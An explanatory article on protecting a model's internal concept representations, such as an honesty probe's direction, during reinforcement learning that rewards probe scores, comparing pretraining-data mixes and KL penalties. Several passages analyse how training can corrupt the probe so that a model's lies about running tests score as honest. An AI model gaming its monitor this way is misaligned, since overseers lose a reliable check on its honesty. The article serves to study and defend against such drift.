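# Predictive losses as anchors for a model's concepts during reinforcement learning

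## How a reward can move the concept it reads

Developers train a large language model in stages. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to predict each next token, a word or piece of a word, in a vast amount of text. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model generates text, some procedure gives that text a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded text more likely. The base model is the model before the reinforcement learning under discussion.

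The reward usually depends only on the text, as when a rater prefers one answer to another or a program passes its tests. Some researchers now compute it instead from the internal representations of concepts such as honesty or harm that a model learns in pretraining, using a simple function to turn a representation into a score. This is attractive when the text is hard to check, but training can change the representation too. The score may go up because the answers became more honest, or because the representation changed and the score stopped tracking honesty.

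An anchor is any term or design in training meant to keep a model, or part of it, close to an earlier state. Some anchors use a predictive loss, which scores how well the model predicts data, in the hope that a representation still needed for prediction cannot change much.

### Activations and probes

A language model processes text in layers. At every token, each layer outputs a long list of numbers, the hidden activation, which the next layer takes as its input. Call it $h$ and think of it as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. For many concepts, the points for texts with the concept and the points for texts without it lie mostly on opposite sides of a flat boundary. A linear probe is such a boundary, fitted to labelled examples:

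$$s(h) = w \cdot h + b$$

Here $w$ is a list of numbers as long as $h$, and $b$ is a single number. To fit the probe, a researcher runs labelled texts through the model, collects the activations, and picks $w$ and $b$ so that the score is high for one label and low for the other. The model's weights don't change. A readout is any function that turns an activation into a score for a concept, and the linear probe is the usual one.

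Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, fitted dishonesty probes to Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, using honest and dishonest answers from a dataset of instructed deception, then trained the model against the probes' score. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probe readouts as the reward in reinforcement learning to reduce hallucinations. Combining the two gives a useful running example, in which the reward for each answer the model generates is an honesty probe's score. This setup resembles a conventional reward model. A commenter on Neel Nanda's essay *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) pointed out that a reward model with a linear last step is basically a probe on the final layer. However, a conventional reward model is a separate network, which doesn't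 change as the language model is trained.

A probe can be wrong even before reinforcement learning starts. It can score well by memorising which words go with which label, so careful researchers also fit a second probe to randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from the first probe's. Even a decent probe makes mistakes. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

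### Why prediction gives a concept work to do

The pretraining loss at each position is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. No label in the data marks a sentence as true or an author as honest. The best available explanation for why a model would still learn to represent truth or honesty is that doing so lowers the loss.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) begin *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* by observing that falsehoods cluster. They used a corpus of news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. The second label is only a loose proxy for a false statement, since an article can truthfully report that something did not happen. About 2.1% of the events were labelled certainly false. If these were spread at random, two events from the same article would both be false about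 0.044% of the time, but the actual figure was 0.090%. A model that detects one falsehood can therefore predict the next one a little better.

To isolate the mechanism, they built a toy language in which each text has four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject, and its attribute. With probability $\rho$ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that infers from the first pair which kind of text it has been given predicts the last token better. With many possible attributes, the saving is

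$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho),$$

the uncertainty in one true-or-false bit. When 99% of texts are true this comes to about 0.08 bits on a single token, which is tiny. Small transformers (the standard language model architecture) learned the distinction anyway. They memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of training, and after around 7,500 batches a linear separation of true from false texts appeared. At roughly the same time the models stopped putting high probability on the correct attribute in false texts.

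A representation like this has a predictive role, meaning that it helps the model predict correctly. This role is distinct from the representation's location or direction in the network. Ravfogel and colleagues found signs of the same role in Llama-3-8B, a model pretrained on ordinary text. The model gave the correct completion of a factual sentence a probability 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding a vector along the truth direction at one middle layer raised the probability of the correct completion, even after false sentences.

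Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) give a similar explanation involving authors in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. Truthful sources resemble each other, so a model can predict text better by inferring what sort of author wrote it. When they fine-tuned Alpaca, an instruction-following model, on truthful answers, its rate of truthful answers on factually unrelated questions rose from 39% to 74%. They also trained a probe to predict from the question alone whether the answer would be truthful. It did so only modestly well, with an F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms) of about 65%, and they acknowledge that it may pick up style or a false premise in the question.

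In the running example of honesty, a model predicts better if it tracks whether a statement is true or whether an author is reliable. It is plausible that the same representation also covers the model's own lies, but this is an extrapolation beyond both findings.

Next-token prediction may keep reinforcing a concept after the concept has formed. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) studied 19 points in the pretraining of two small models. For 12 concepts, such as part of speech, they measured how much of the next-token loss's sensitivity to the activations fell along the directions a probe uses, and compared this share with that of a probe fitted to random labels. From step 64 onward, the real concept had the larger share in about 90% of measurements on the larger model. In nearly half of the layer-by-layer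 histories, the share peaked more than once, and it could keep rising and falling after the probe's accuracy had levelled off. Wang and colleagues suggest that concepts may need continual reinforcement. If so, a reinforcement learning run that drops next-token prediction removes a source of that reinforcement. However, none of the 12 concepts is much like honesty, and Wang and colleagues warn that this kind of sensitivity does not show that a model uses a concept.

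### The two parts of the gradient

Let $\theta$ stand for the model's weights, $\tau$ for a text it generates, $\pi_\theta(\tau)$ for the probability of that text, and $s_\theta(\tau)$ for the honesty score, computed from the model's own activations on the text. The expected reward is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau \pi_\theta(\tau)\, s_\theta(\tau).$$

Training moves the weights in the direction that raises $J$ fastest, which is its gradient. The weights appear in both factors, so the product rule gives two sums. Substituting $\nabla \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla \log \pi_\theta$ in the first turns both into averages over generated texts:

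$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[s_\theta(\tau)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(\tau)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla s_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) derives the general version, and *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) writes it out for concept scores.

The first term is the policy gradient used in ordinary reinforcement learning. The model generates some texts, each gets a score, and the update makes each text more or less likely in proportion to its score. The score is a number fixed when the text is sampled, so it could come from a person pressing a button.

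The second term is available only because the score is a differentiable function of the weights. With $w$ and $b$ fixed, a given text's score can change only if its activation changes, so this term pushes activations along $w$ while the text stays the same. Developers can include the term by attaching the score, which lets gradients flow back through it into the activations. Detaching the score blocks that path and leaves only the policy gradient. Libon and colleagues attached the score, while Prasad and colleagues detached it.

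Suppose a user asks the model whether it ran the tests, and it did not. Half the time it answers "No", which scores +1, and half the time it answers "Yes", which scores −1, so the average reward is 0. The policy gradient shifts probability from "Yes" to "No", and the average reaches 1 if the model stops lying. The average also reaches 1 if the weights change so that "Yes" scores +1, but then the model lies as often as before. The second term pushes the weights toward this outcome. It threatens the readout directly because it only changes how a fixed text is read.

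Some of these changes are harmless. If training adds the same vector to every activation, all scores rise by the same amount and honest answers still score higher than dishonest ones. Training does damage when it raises the scores of dishonest answers more than those of honest ones. The loss that Libon and colleagues used works this way, because it is zero for tokens already well on the wanted side of the boundary and pushes only the other tokens toward that side.

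The policy gradient can also damage the readout indirectly. The same weights produce the text and the activations, so an update that changes what the model writes also shifts its activations. Fel and colleagues stress that detaching the score does not freeze the reader. Reinforcement learning also searches over texts, and it can find dishonest answers whose wording happens to score as honest. An unchanged readout may then become useless on the model's new answers while still sorting the old ones correctly.

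In February 2026 Nanda wrote that nobody knew how much safer the detached score is. One commenter expected detaching to be worse, because gradients through one probe would probably fool only that probe, while reinforcement learning might produce evasion that carries over to other probes. Later experiments by Fel and colleagues favour detaching, at least for the original probe.

### Three questions that come apart

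After the run, the developer may want to find out what happened to the concept. The reward was supposed to change which answers the model gives without removing its representation of dishonesty, which helps it predict what a liar in a novel says next. Fel and colleagues make the same distinction between what a model expresses and what it relies on. To refuse a harmful request, for example, a model must represent the harm without producing any.

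Asking whether a concept is still tied to its role combines three questions. The simplest is whether the original readout, the probe as fitted before training, still classifies correctly. Readout drift is a change, caused by training, in what the probe's score tracks. The usual test is to run labelled texts that played no part in fitting the probe through the trained model and compute the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen honest text scores higher than a randomly chosen dishonest one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. A value well below 0.5, such as the 0.30 that Fel and colleagues found in one long run, means that the probe tends to score dishonest texts higher than honest ones.

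AUROC should be measured on the same texts before and after training. If it is measured on fresh answers from the trained model, a drop could come from changed activations or from new kinds of answer. AUROC also depends only on how the scores are ranked. A reward uses the score's actual value and a monitor needs a cut-off, so either can go wrong while AUROC stays the same.

Nor does a moved direction mean a failed readout. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* followed probes for harmful requests from base models in four families to two kinds of further-trained successor. The concept's direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees and the old probes kept a similar AUROC. Geometry makes this unsurprising. If the scores of the two groups follow bell curves with the same spread $\sigma$ and means a distance $\Delta$ apart, then

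$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the probe originally pointed straight along the difference between the groups, and that difference rotates by 35 degrees with the spread unchanged. The gap shrinks to $\cos 35° \approx 0.82$ of its old size, and an AUROC of 0.95 becomes about 0.91.

If the original readout has failed, the next test is to fit a new linear probe to the trained model's activations and compute its AUROC on held-out texts. If the new probe works, the concept has moved but remains linearly readable. If only a nonlinear probe works, the layer still contains the information, but no longer in a linearly readable form. In the dishonesty experiments of Libon and colleagues, linear probes refitted after training reached AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99, against 0.99 on the base model. Refitting is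 a lenient test, because the new probe can use anything that correlates with its labels. It also needs fresh labels, which the developer may have turned to a probe to avoid.

Neither result settles whether the model's predictions still depend on the representation. Testing that requires changing the representation and seeing whether the predictions change. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Amnesic Probing* with BERT, an early language model that fills in words from their context. They removed from the activations every direction that let a linear probe detect a grammatical property, then measured how accurately the model predicted words. For comparison, they also removed the same number of random directions. Removing coarse part of speech cut accuracy from 94% to 62%, while removing random directions cut it only to 90%. A probe could detect the beginnings of phrases with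 85% accuracy, but removing that information left word prediction at 94%, so the model apparently wasn't using it at that layer.

Their removal method was blunt because it sometimes had to delete hundreds of directions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeats the experiment with two gentler methods. For two of the properties, removing random directions with the old method cut accuracy on masked words from 57% to below 10%, which is too low for a useful comparison. With the new methods, accuracy stayed above 56% after random removal and fell to between 34% and 48% after removal of the real properties, so the approach still works with better tools.

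For the honesty probe, the matching test would remove the honesty direction from both the base model and the trained model, and compare the rise in next-token loss on ordinary text with the rise from removing a random direction. The direction removed from the trained model has to be refitted to that model, because otherwise a concept that had only moved would look unused. A model that lies freely can still do well on all three tests, so honest behaviour has to be measured separately.

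### Limiting drift or delaying it

An anchor limits readout drift if it keeps the drift below a fixed level no matter how long training continues. If the readout takes more updates but still ends up where it would have without the anchor, the anchor has only delayed the drift.

A one-dimensional sketch shows what decides between them. Let $x$ be how far training has moved the representation, and suppose each unit of movement earns reward $g$. The anchor charges $\tfrac{1}{2}\beta k x^2$, where $\beta$ is the weight the developer gives it and $k$ is how steeply its cost grows with this particular movement. Training then settles at

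$$x = \frac{g}{\beta k}.$$

When $k$ is above zero, the anchor sets a limit, and a larger $\beta$ tightens it, though the limit may still lie beyond the point where the readout fails. When $k$ is zero, there is no limit at any value of $\beta$. A real network can move in an enormous number of directions, so an anchor may block the short routes to a higher score but leave open a roundabout one that it does not penalize. Training takes longer to find that route, so the anchor only delays the movement. In a short experiment, this delay looks the same as a limit, and Fel and colleagues caution that an intervention that looks benign over a short run may defeat its monitor over a longer one.

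The question for any anchor is whether it limits drift or only delays it. There are four main kinds of anchor. A pretraining mix adds next-token loss on ordinary text to each reinforcement learning update, so that the concept stays useful for prediction. A KL penalty raises the loss when the model's output probabilities move away from those of the base model. Penalties on hidden states, features or weights raise it when the network changes internally. Other designs keep the reward's gradient out of the representation, either by detaching the score or by computing it from a frozen copy of the base model. The idea is that prediction should shape a model's beliefs and reward should shape only its aims.

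## Mixing next-token prediction into reinforcement learning

The most direct way to keep a concept useful for prediction is to continue training the model to predict. Developers were already doing this in 2022, but to restore reading comprehension and translation abilities that reinforcement learning had weakened, not to protect a probe.

### One update

In the running example, where the reward is an honesty probe's score, a single update with a pretraining mix goes as follows.

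1. The model generates answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The probe turns the activations on each answer into a score.
3. From these scores the training program computes the policy gradient, which gives a change for each weight.
4. The program draws a batch of ordinary text, such as web pages and books. The model generates nothing here and only predicts each next token.
5. The program computes the change in each weight that would lower the next-token loss on this text.
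6. The program multiplies this second set of changes by a coefficient $\gamma$, adds it to the first, and adjusts the weights once.

Suppose the policy gradient would raise one weight by 0.30, while the gradient from predicting the text would lower it by 0.01. The weight then rises by 0.29 with $\gamma = 1$ and by 0.022 with $\gamma = 27.8$. If the policy gradient would also raise a second weight by 0.30, but that weight has no effect on how well the model predicts the text, it rises by the full 0.30 whatever $\gamma$ is. Steps 4 and 5 don't use the probe, so the mix protects the honesty representation only as far as the model needs it to predict that batch of text.

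Training on a second task alongside the reward had already worked in game-playing agents. In *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (2016), Jaderberg and colleagues gave an agent called UNREAL three extra tasks: learning to change the pixels in different parts of the screen, predicting the next reward from the three preceding frames, and practising its estimates of future reward on stored experience. *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that these tasks affect the agent's choices indirectly, by shaping the features from which it computes them. On a set of maze games called Labyrinth, the extra tasks raised the average score from 54% to 87% of human level. Learning to control the pixels helped more than predicting how they would change. UNREAL used its extra tasks to build good features, whereas a pretraining mix is meant to preserve features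 the model already has.

### The InstructGPT experiments

The standard version for language models comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. They first fine-tuned it on answers written by people, then trained a separate reward model on people's rankings of answers, and finally used that reward model for reinforcement learning. Their algorithm was PPO (proximal policy optimization), a policy gradient method that restricts how far one update can move the probabilities. They called the version with a pretraining mix PPO-ptx. It maximises

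$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \pi_\theta}\!\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z)\big].$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the model's answer, and $r$ is the reward model's score. $\pi_0$ is the base model, already trained on the human-written answers. The term with $\beta$ is a KL penalty. The last term mixes in next-token prediction, where $z$ is a text from GPT-3's training data $D$. Ouyang and colleagues set $\beta = 0.02$ and $\gamma = 27.8$. Plain PPO is the same objective with $\gamma = 0$.

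The run covered 256,000 answers to about 31,000 different prompts. For every answer, the researchers drew eight random pretraining examples, or about two million in all. They also mixed 10% pretraining data into the supervised stage before reinforcement learning, but this had little effect on the final results.

Plain PPO did badly on several public benchmarks. These are scores for the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, when the prompt included a few solved examples:

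| Benchmark | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reasoning about a passage (F1) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible continuation (%) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Mixing next-token prediction into PPO (PPO-ptx) restored most of the performance lost with PPO alone, and people liked the model's answers about as much as before. It restored less when the prompt contained no solved examples. In that setting, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, PPO 13.1 and PPO-ptx 15.2. A model trained only on the human-written answers scored 15.8, so reinforcement learning was probably not the main cause of the drop from GPT-3's score.

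The results on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, are less encouraging for protecting honesty. With a plain question-and-answer prompt, PPO raised the smallest model's share of true answers from 31% to 55%, and adding the mix brought it back down to 30%. In the largest model the drop from adding the mix was smaller, from 76% to 71%. A plausible explanation is that web text contains these misconceptions, so a model that predicts it well will sometimes repeat them. Such a model can still represent the difference between true and false, so a mix may preserve a concept and still work against the behaviour that the reward is meant to produce.

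Ouyang and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, a stronger KL penalty. They took the 1.3-billion-parameter model, removed the pretraining mix, and raised $\beta$ in steps up to 2.0, a hundred times its usual value. Scores on SQuAD and DROP never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply. With the mix, a $\gamma$ of 20 or more restored both scores and lowered the reward only slightly. They concluded that the pretraining data itself was critical.

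The likely reason is that the two terms use different text. This KL penalty compares the models only on answers to customers' prompts, so it doesn't directly penalize worse predictions on other text, such as an encyclopedia article. It also penalizes every difference between the models on those answers, including changes the reward is meant to produce. Raising $\beta$ therefore lowers the reward long before it protects reading comprehension.

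It is unclear whether the mix limits the damage or only delays it. Ouyang and colleagues trained the small model for twice as long with the mix in place, on 512,000 answers instead of 256,000, using three random seeds. Its scores on DROP and SQuAD started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below, so the setting that had looked sufficient in the shorter run was not quite sufficient in the longer ones. The decline was small, and the runs were too short to tell whether it would have levelled off.

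### Choosing the text, the ratio and the weight

Later developers used the same method with different settings. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mix with about half as much pretraining data as PPO data and a coefficient of 0.5. The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) calls for far more pretraining data than PPO data. Coefficients from different groups, such as 0.5 and 27.8, are hard to compare because their effect depends on the scale of the reward and on how each group averages its losses.

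Qwen's developers found that too large a coefficient hindered learning from the reward, and that too small a one barely helped. Their KL penalty alone was enough to protect common sense and reading comprehension, but not code and mathematics. The reading comprehension finding disagrees with InstructGPT's. They say their finding about the KL penalty holds for their specific reward model, and a different reward may well change the model differently.

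Other groups replaced random pretraining text with a small, selected set. Hou, Niu and colleagues (2024) describe the training of ChatGLM, a Chinese assistant, in *ChatGLM-RLHF*. After reinforcement learning, the model sometimes produced invalid JSON, a format that other programs need to read. When asked who it was, it said "an AI assistant" and no longer gave its name. These problems appeared despite a KL penalty, so they added next-token loss on a small number of human-written answers to specific kinds of task. They recommend this to reduce the problem, but their reported ablations test other parts of the training, so it is hard to know how much the extra loss contributed.

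The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar choice in a much larger model, with a trillion parameters. Its developers added what they call a PTX loss on hand-selected, high-quality samples to prevent forgetting and to keep the model from overfitting to the limited set of tasks in its reinforcement learning. They report that the loss substantially improved performance across a broader range of domains, but they don't give its coefficient or compare the results with training without it.

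All of these groups chose their text to protect benchmarks or particular skills. To protect a concept, a developer needs text that is easier to predict for a model that has the concept. Random web text may be a poor choice for honesty. In the toy language of Ravfogel and colleagues, telling true texts from false ones reduced the loss very little when nearly all texts were true. If the reduction is similarly small in real text, a random batch only weakly opposes a change that damages the model's ability to tell true from false, and most of the batch's gradient concerns grammar, names and other features of web pages. A mix with more trial transcripts, fact-checks and novels about liars should oppose such a change more strongly at the same $\gamma$. This prediction is based on the mechanism, and none of the experiments above tested it.

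The timing of predictive training may also matter. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained small models in three stages, for example on web text, then on text about music, and then on chemistry. In some runs, they mixed part of the music text into the first stage. Those models predicted music almost exactly as well as the others at the end of the second stage, but forgot less of it during the third. Replaying earlier data during the second stage also helped models retain it later. All the training was supervised, and the researchers measured loss rather than representations, but the result suggests that a developer could start strengthening a concept before reinforcement learning begins.

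Mixing in next-token prediction need not slow learning of the new task. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) calls replaying earlier data the most widely adopted defence against forgetting. It cites work by Kotha and Liang in which replaying generic pretraining text made learning the target task up to about twice as data-efficient.

### Why some developers leave the mix out

Reinforcement learning may no longer need this defence. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives a reinforcement learning objective with no PTX loss, though the developers may still have used one, since the formula for Kimi K2 also left it out and the text described it separately. A developer might drop the loss because larger models can improve without it. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), Anthropic's experiments in 2022 improved models with 13 and 52 billion parameters on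 nearly all standard evaluations without any pretraining mix, although smaller models got worse.

Recent comparisons also suggest that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports negligible forgetting of instruction following after reinforcement learning in a family of reasoning models. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning on mathematics left other abilities intact, while recipes based on supervised fine-tuning reduced them by 5 to 8 percentage points. Running a supervised loss in parallel with reinforcement learning did about as well as reinforcement learning alone. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes the advantage of reinforcement learning to training on the model's own outputs. Since the model already assigns such text fairly high probability,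 learning from it presumably requires smaller changes.

This is good evidence that a developer can often leave next-token prediction out of reinforcement learning without lowering benchmark scores. It is much weaker evidence that a probe would still work, because a model could keep all of its benchmark scores while the representation that the probe uses changed. A reward for correct mathematics doesn't put pressure on any particular representation, whereas an attached honesty score puts pressure on exactly the one that the probe uses.

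### Evidence from activations

The best evidence that a mix affects activations as well as test scores comes from Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They studied 33 models that other researchers or they themselves had fine-tuned on something narrow, such as false facts about baking cakes or risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated web texts, took the activations at a middle layer for the first five tokens, and averaged the difference:

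$$\bar\delta_j = \text{average of } \big(h_j^{\text{fine-tuned}} - h_j^{\text{original}}\big).$$

This average reflected the fine-tuning data, even though the texts had nothing to do with cakes. When the researchers added a multiple of $\bar\delta_j$ to the model's activations while it answered ordinary prompts, the model wrote text that resembled the fine-tuning data. They also gave the results to a GPT-5 agent and asked it to identify the subject of each model's training. With five further queries to the models, the agent identified the broad subject in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for an agent without this information, even with fifty queries.

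They then checked whether the models were using the shift. In each fine-tuned model, they replaced only the part of the activation along $\bar\delta$ with the corresponding part from the original model. The loss on the fine-tuning data went up, so the shift had helped the model predict that data. On ordinary web text, the loss went down in two of the three models, so the shift had been hurting predictions there. In the third, Gemma3 1B, the loss rose slightly, but it also rose when they replaced the part along comparison directions. Minder and colleagues interpret the shift as overfitting. Every fine-tuning document was about the same subject, so the model could lower its loss by representing that subject all the time.

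If the shift makes ordinary text harder to predict, then including ordinary text in the training data should counteract it. An experiment tested this by mixing 40,000 fine-tuning documents about false facts with web text from C4, a public pretraining dataset, in ratios from 1:0.1 to 1:2. Even 4,000 web texts reduced the traces considerably. At 1:1, the agent's average grade no longer rose above 2 out of 5, the grade for finding only the general topic. At 1:2, adding the remaining shift to the activations had almost no recognisable effect in any of the three models, though in Qwen3 1.7B some related words never disappeared.

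In Llama 3.2 1B, the mix reduced the traces to the baseline at the lowest ratio, but the model also learned the false facts less well. The other two models had a milder version of the same trade-off. With a probe as the reward, the equivalent drawback would be that the model learns less of the behaviour the probe is meant to reward.

This result may not carry over directly to the honesty probe, because the experiment used supervised fine-tuning. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning quickly added highly specialised features, while reinforcement learning largely preserved the base model's representations. Mixing in next-token prediction may therefore have less of a shift to remove in reinforcement learning. Minder and colleagues likewise found few or no traces after broad training of the kind that turns a model into a chat assistant. But reinforcement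 learning against a single probe is narrow, so it may act more like training on the cake documents.

The other reason is that the experiment measured an average shift. A shift common to all texts doesn't change how a probe ranks them, and an average over unrelated web pages can't show whether honest and dishonest texts shifted differently. The experiment shows that next-token loss can remove an internal change that makes ordinary text harder to predict, but it doesn't show whether the loss would keep a probe's AUROC from falling.

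### What the mix leaves unconstrained

A pretraining mix penalizes the model only for worse predictions on the texts in the mix. In the running example, the probe reads the model's own answers, which usually sit in a chat format with special markers between the speakers. Web pages and books contain few such markers, so the two settings are easy to distinguish and the network can learn to process them differently. In InstructGPT, the mix restored predictions on ordinary text and hardly changed how much people liked the answers, which suggests that the model could do well on both parts of the objective at once. That was desirable for InstructGPT's behaviour, but with a probe as the reward, it also means that the honesty representation could stay intact on novels and drift on chats. A developer who measures AUROC only on ordinary documents would miss that drift.

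The mix could also include chats, some of which contain lies by the assistant. Next-token loss on a lie would train the model to write it, so the loss could be computed only on the text that follows, such as an angry reply from a user who has found out. The model would predict that reply better if it had recognized the lie. None of these groups tried this.

Next-token loss also doesn't compare the model with the base model. It rewards good predictions, whatever internal state produces them. PPO-ptx ended up better than GPT-3 on HellaSwag, so mixing in next-token prediction had not simply kept the model as it was. A model that keeps improving at prediction may reorganise its representations, so the probe is no more guaranteed to work after prediction improves than after it gets worse.

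Finally, some internal changes don't affect the model's predictions. Suppose training reverses the honesty direction at the probe's layer, so that lies produce the activations that honest statements used to produce, and the later layers change to compensate. The model still assigns the same probabilities to every text, so the next-token loss is unchanged, and neither a better mix nor a larger $\gamma$ would help. A probe refitted to the trained model would work as well as before, but the reward still comes from the original probe, which now gives its highest scores to lies.

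## KL penalties toward the base model

Unlike a pretraining mix, a KL penalty compares the trained model with the base model, and it increases the loss whenever the two assign different probabilities to the same text. When the reward for each answer is fixed, the penalty sets a definite limit on how far the model's answers can change. This limit does not apply to the model's activations, which a probe reads.

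### Two directions of divergence

Let $\pi(y)$ be the trained model's probability of an answer $y$, and $\pi_0(y)$ the base model's. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from one to the other is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The KL divergence is the average, over answers the trained model writes, of the log ratio of the trained model's probability for the answer to the base model's. It is zero if the two models assign the same probability to every answer and positive otherwise. For answers of many tokens, it equals the sum of the divergences between the models' next-token probabilities, averaged over the answers the trained model writes.

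The KL divergence depends on the order of the two models. Suppose the base model gives a certain answer 1% of the time and the trained model gives it 60% of the time, with the other answers keeping their relative shares. Then $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$ is 2.09 and $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$ is 0.86. The first is large when the trained model often writes something the base model would hardly ever write, and the second is large when the trained model stops writing something the base model wrote often. If the base model gives only two answers, equally often, and training removes one, the first is only 0.69 but the second is infinite.

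The usual penalty in reinforcement learning is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$. Most researchers call this the reverse KL, but Tang and Munos (2025) use that name for $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$ in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, so writing out the formula is safer. $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$ is closely related to the pretraining mix, because next-token loss on text written by the base model equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$ plus a constant.

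### Which text the penalty covers

InstructGPT's KL penalty was computed on the model's own answers, and most later ones are too. This has a clear advantage in the running example of the honesty probe, because if the model starts writing strange answers that the probe wrongly scores as honest, the penalty applies to those answers. But the InstructGPT experiments suggest that the penalty gives little protection on text the model never writes during training.

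A developer can instead collect a fixed pool of benign text, such as harmless conversations, run both models over it, and compare their next-token probabilities at every position. The pool keeps covering the same material even if the model no longer writes anything like it. However, this penalty does not directly discourage answers unlike the text in the pool, and an answer that fools the probe may well be one of these. A fixed pool is therefore better suited to preserving ordinary behaviour, while a penalty on the model's own answers is better suited to limiting exploitation of the reward. The result derived next holds only when the penalty is computed on the model's own answers.

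### Where training settles

With a penalty of weight $\beta$, training maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

To find the best $\pi$, write the reward as $r = \beta\log e^{r/\beta}$ and move it inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right].$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution, but it may not sum to 1. Call its sum $Z$ and divide by it:

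$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term of $J$ doesn't depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the same identity. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets $\pi^*$ as a Bayesian update, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

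How far the model moves from the base model can depend strongly on $\beta$. Suppose the base model gives an answer 1% of the time, and that answer's reward is 1 higher than every other answer's. Its odds start at 1 to 99, and the formula multiplies them by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, the odds grow 2.7-fold and the answer's final probability is about 2.7%. With $\beta = 0.2$, they grow 148-fold and the probability is 60%. With $\beta = 0.1$, they grow 22,000-fold and the probability is 99.55%.

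Only the ratio of reward to $\beta$ matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. The number of updates doesn't appear in the formula, so a fixed penalty limits how much the outputs change however long training runs, provided the reward for each answer stays the same.

A probe reward may not satisfy that condition. For example, training could enlarge activations along the probe's direction, so that the gap between the two scores grows from 1 to 10. With $\beta$ fixed at 1, this would move the end point from 2.7% to 99.55%.

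An attached score creates a worse problem, because the KL penalty can then favor readout drift over honesty. In the earlier example, the model lies half the time about whether it ran the tests. Without a penalty, it can earn the full reward of 1 either by becoming honest or by changing the readout so that the lie also scores +1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the most it can earn by changing its answers is 0.93, because the penalty for diverging from the base model reduces the reward. If the weights can change the readout without changing the output probabilities, the model incurs no penalty and still earns 1.

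### In the reward or in the loss

Developers add the penalty in two ways. One is to subtract $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ from each answer's reward, as InstructGPT's developers did, so that it enters the policy gradient like any other part of the reward. The other is to add an estimate of the divergence directly to the loss and differentiate it automatically. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a method that compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt, made the second approach popular.

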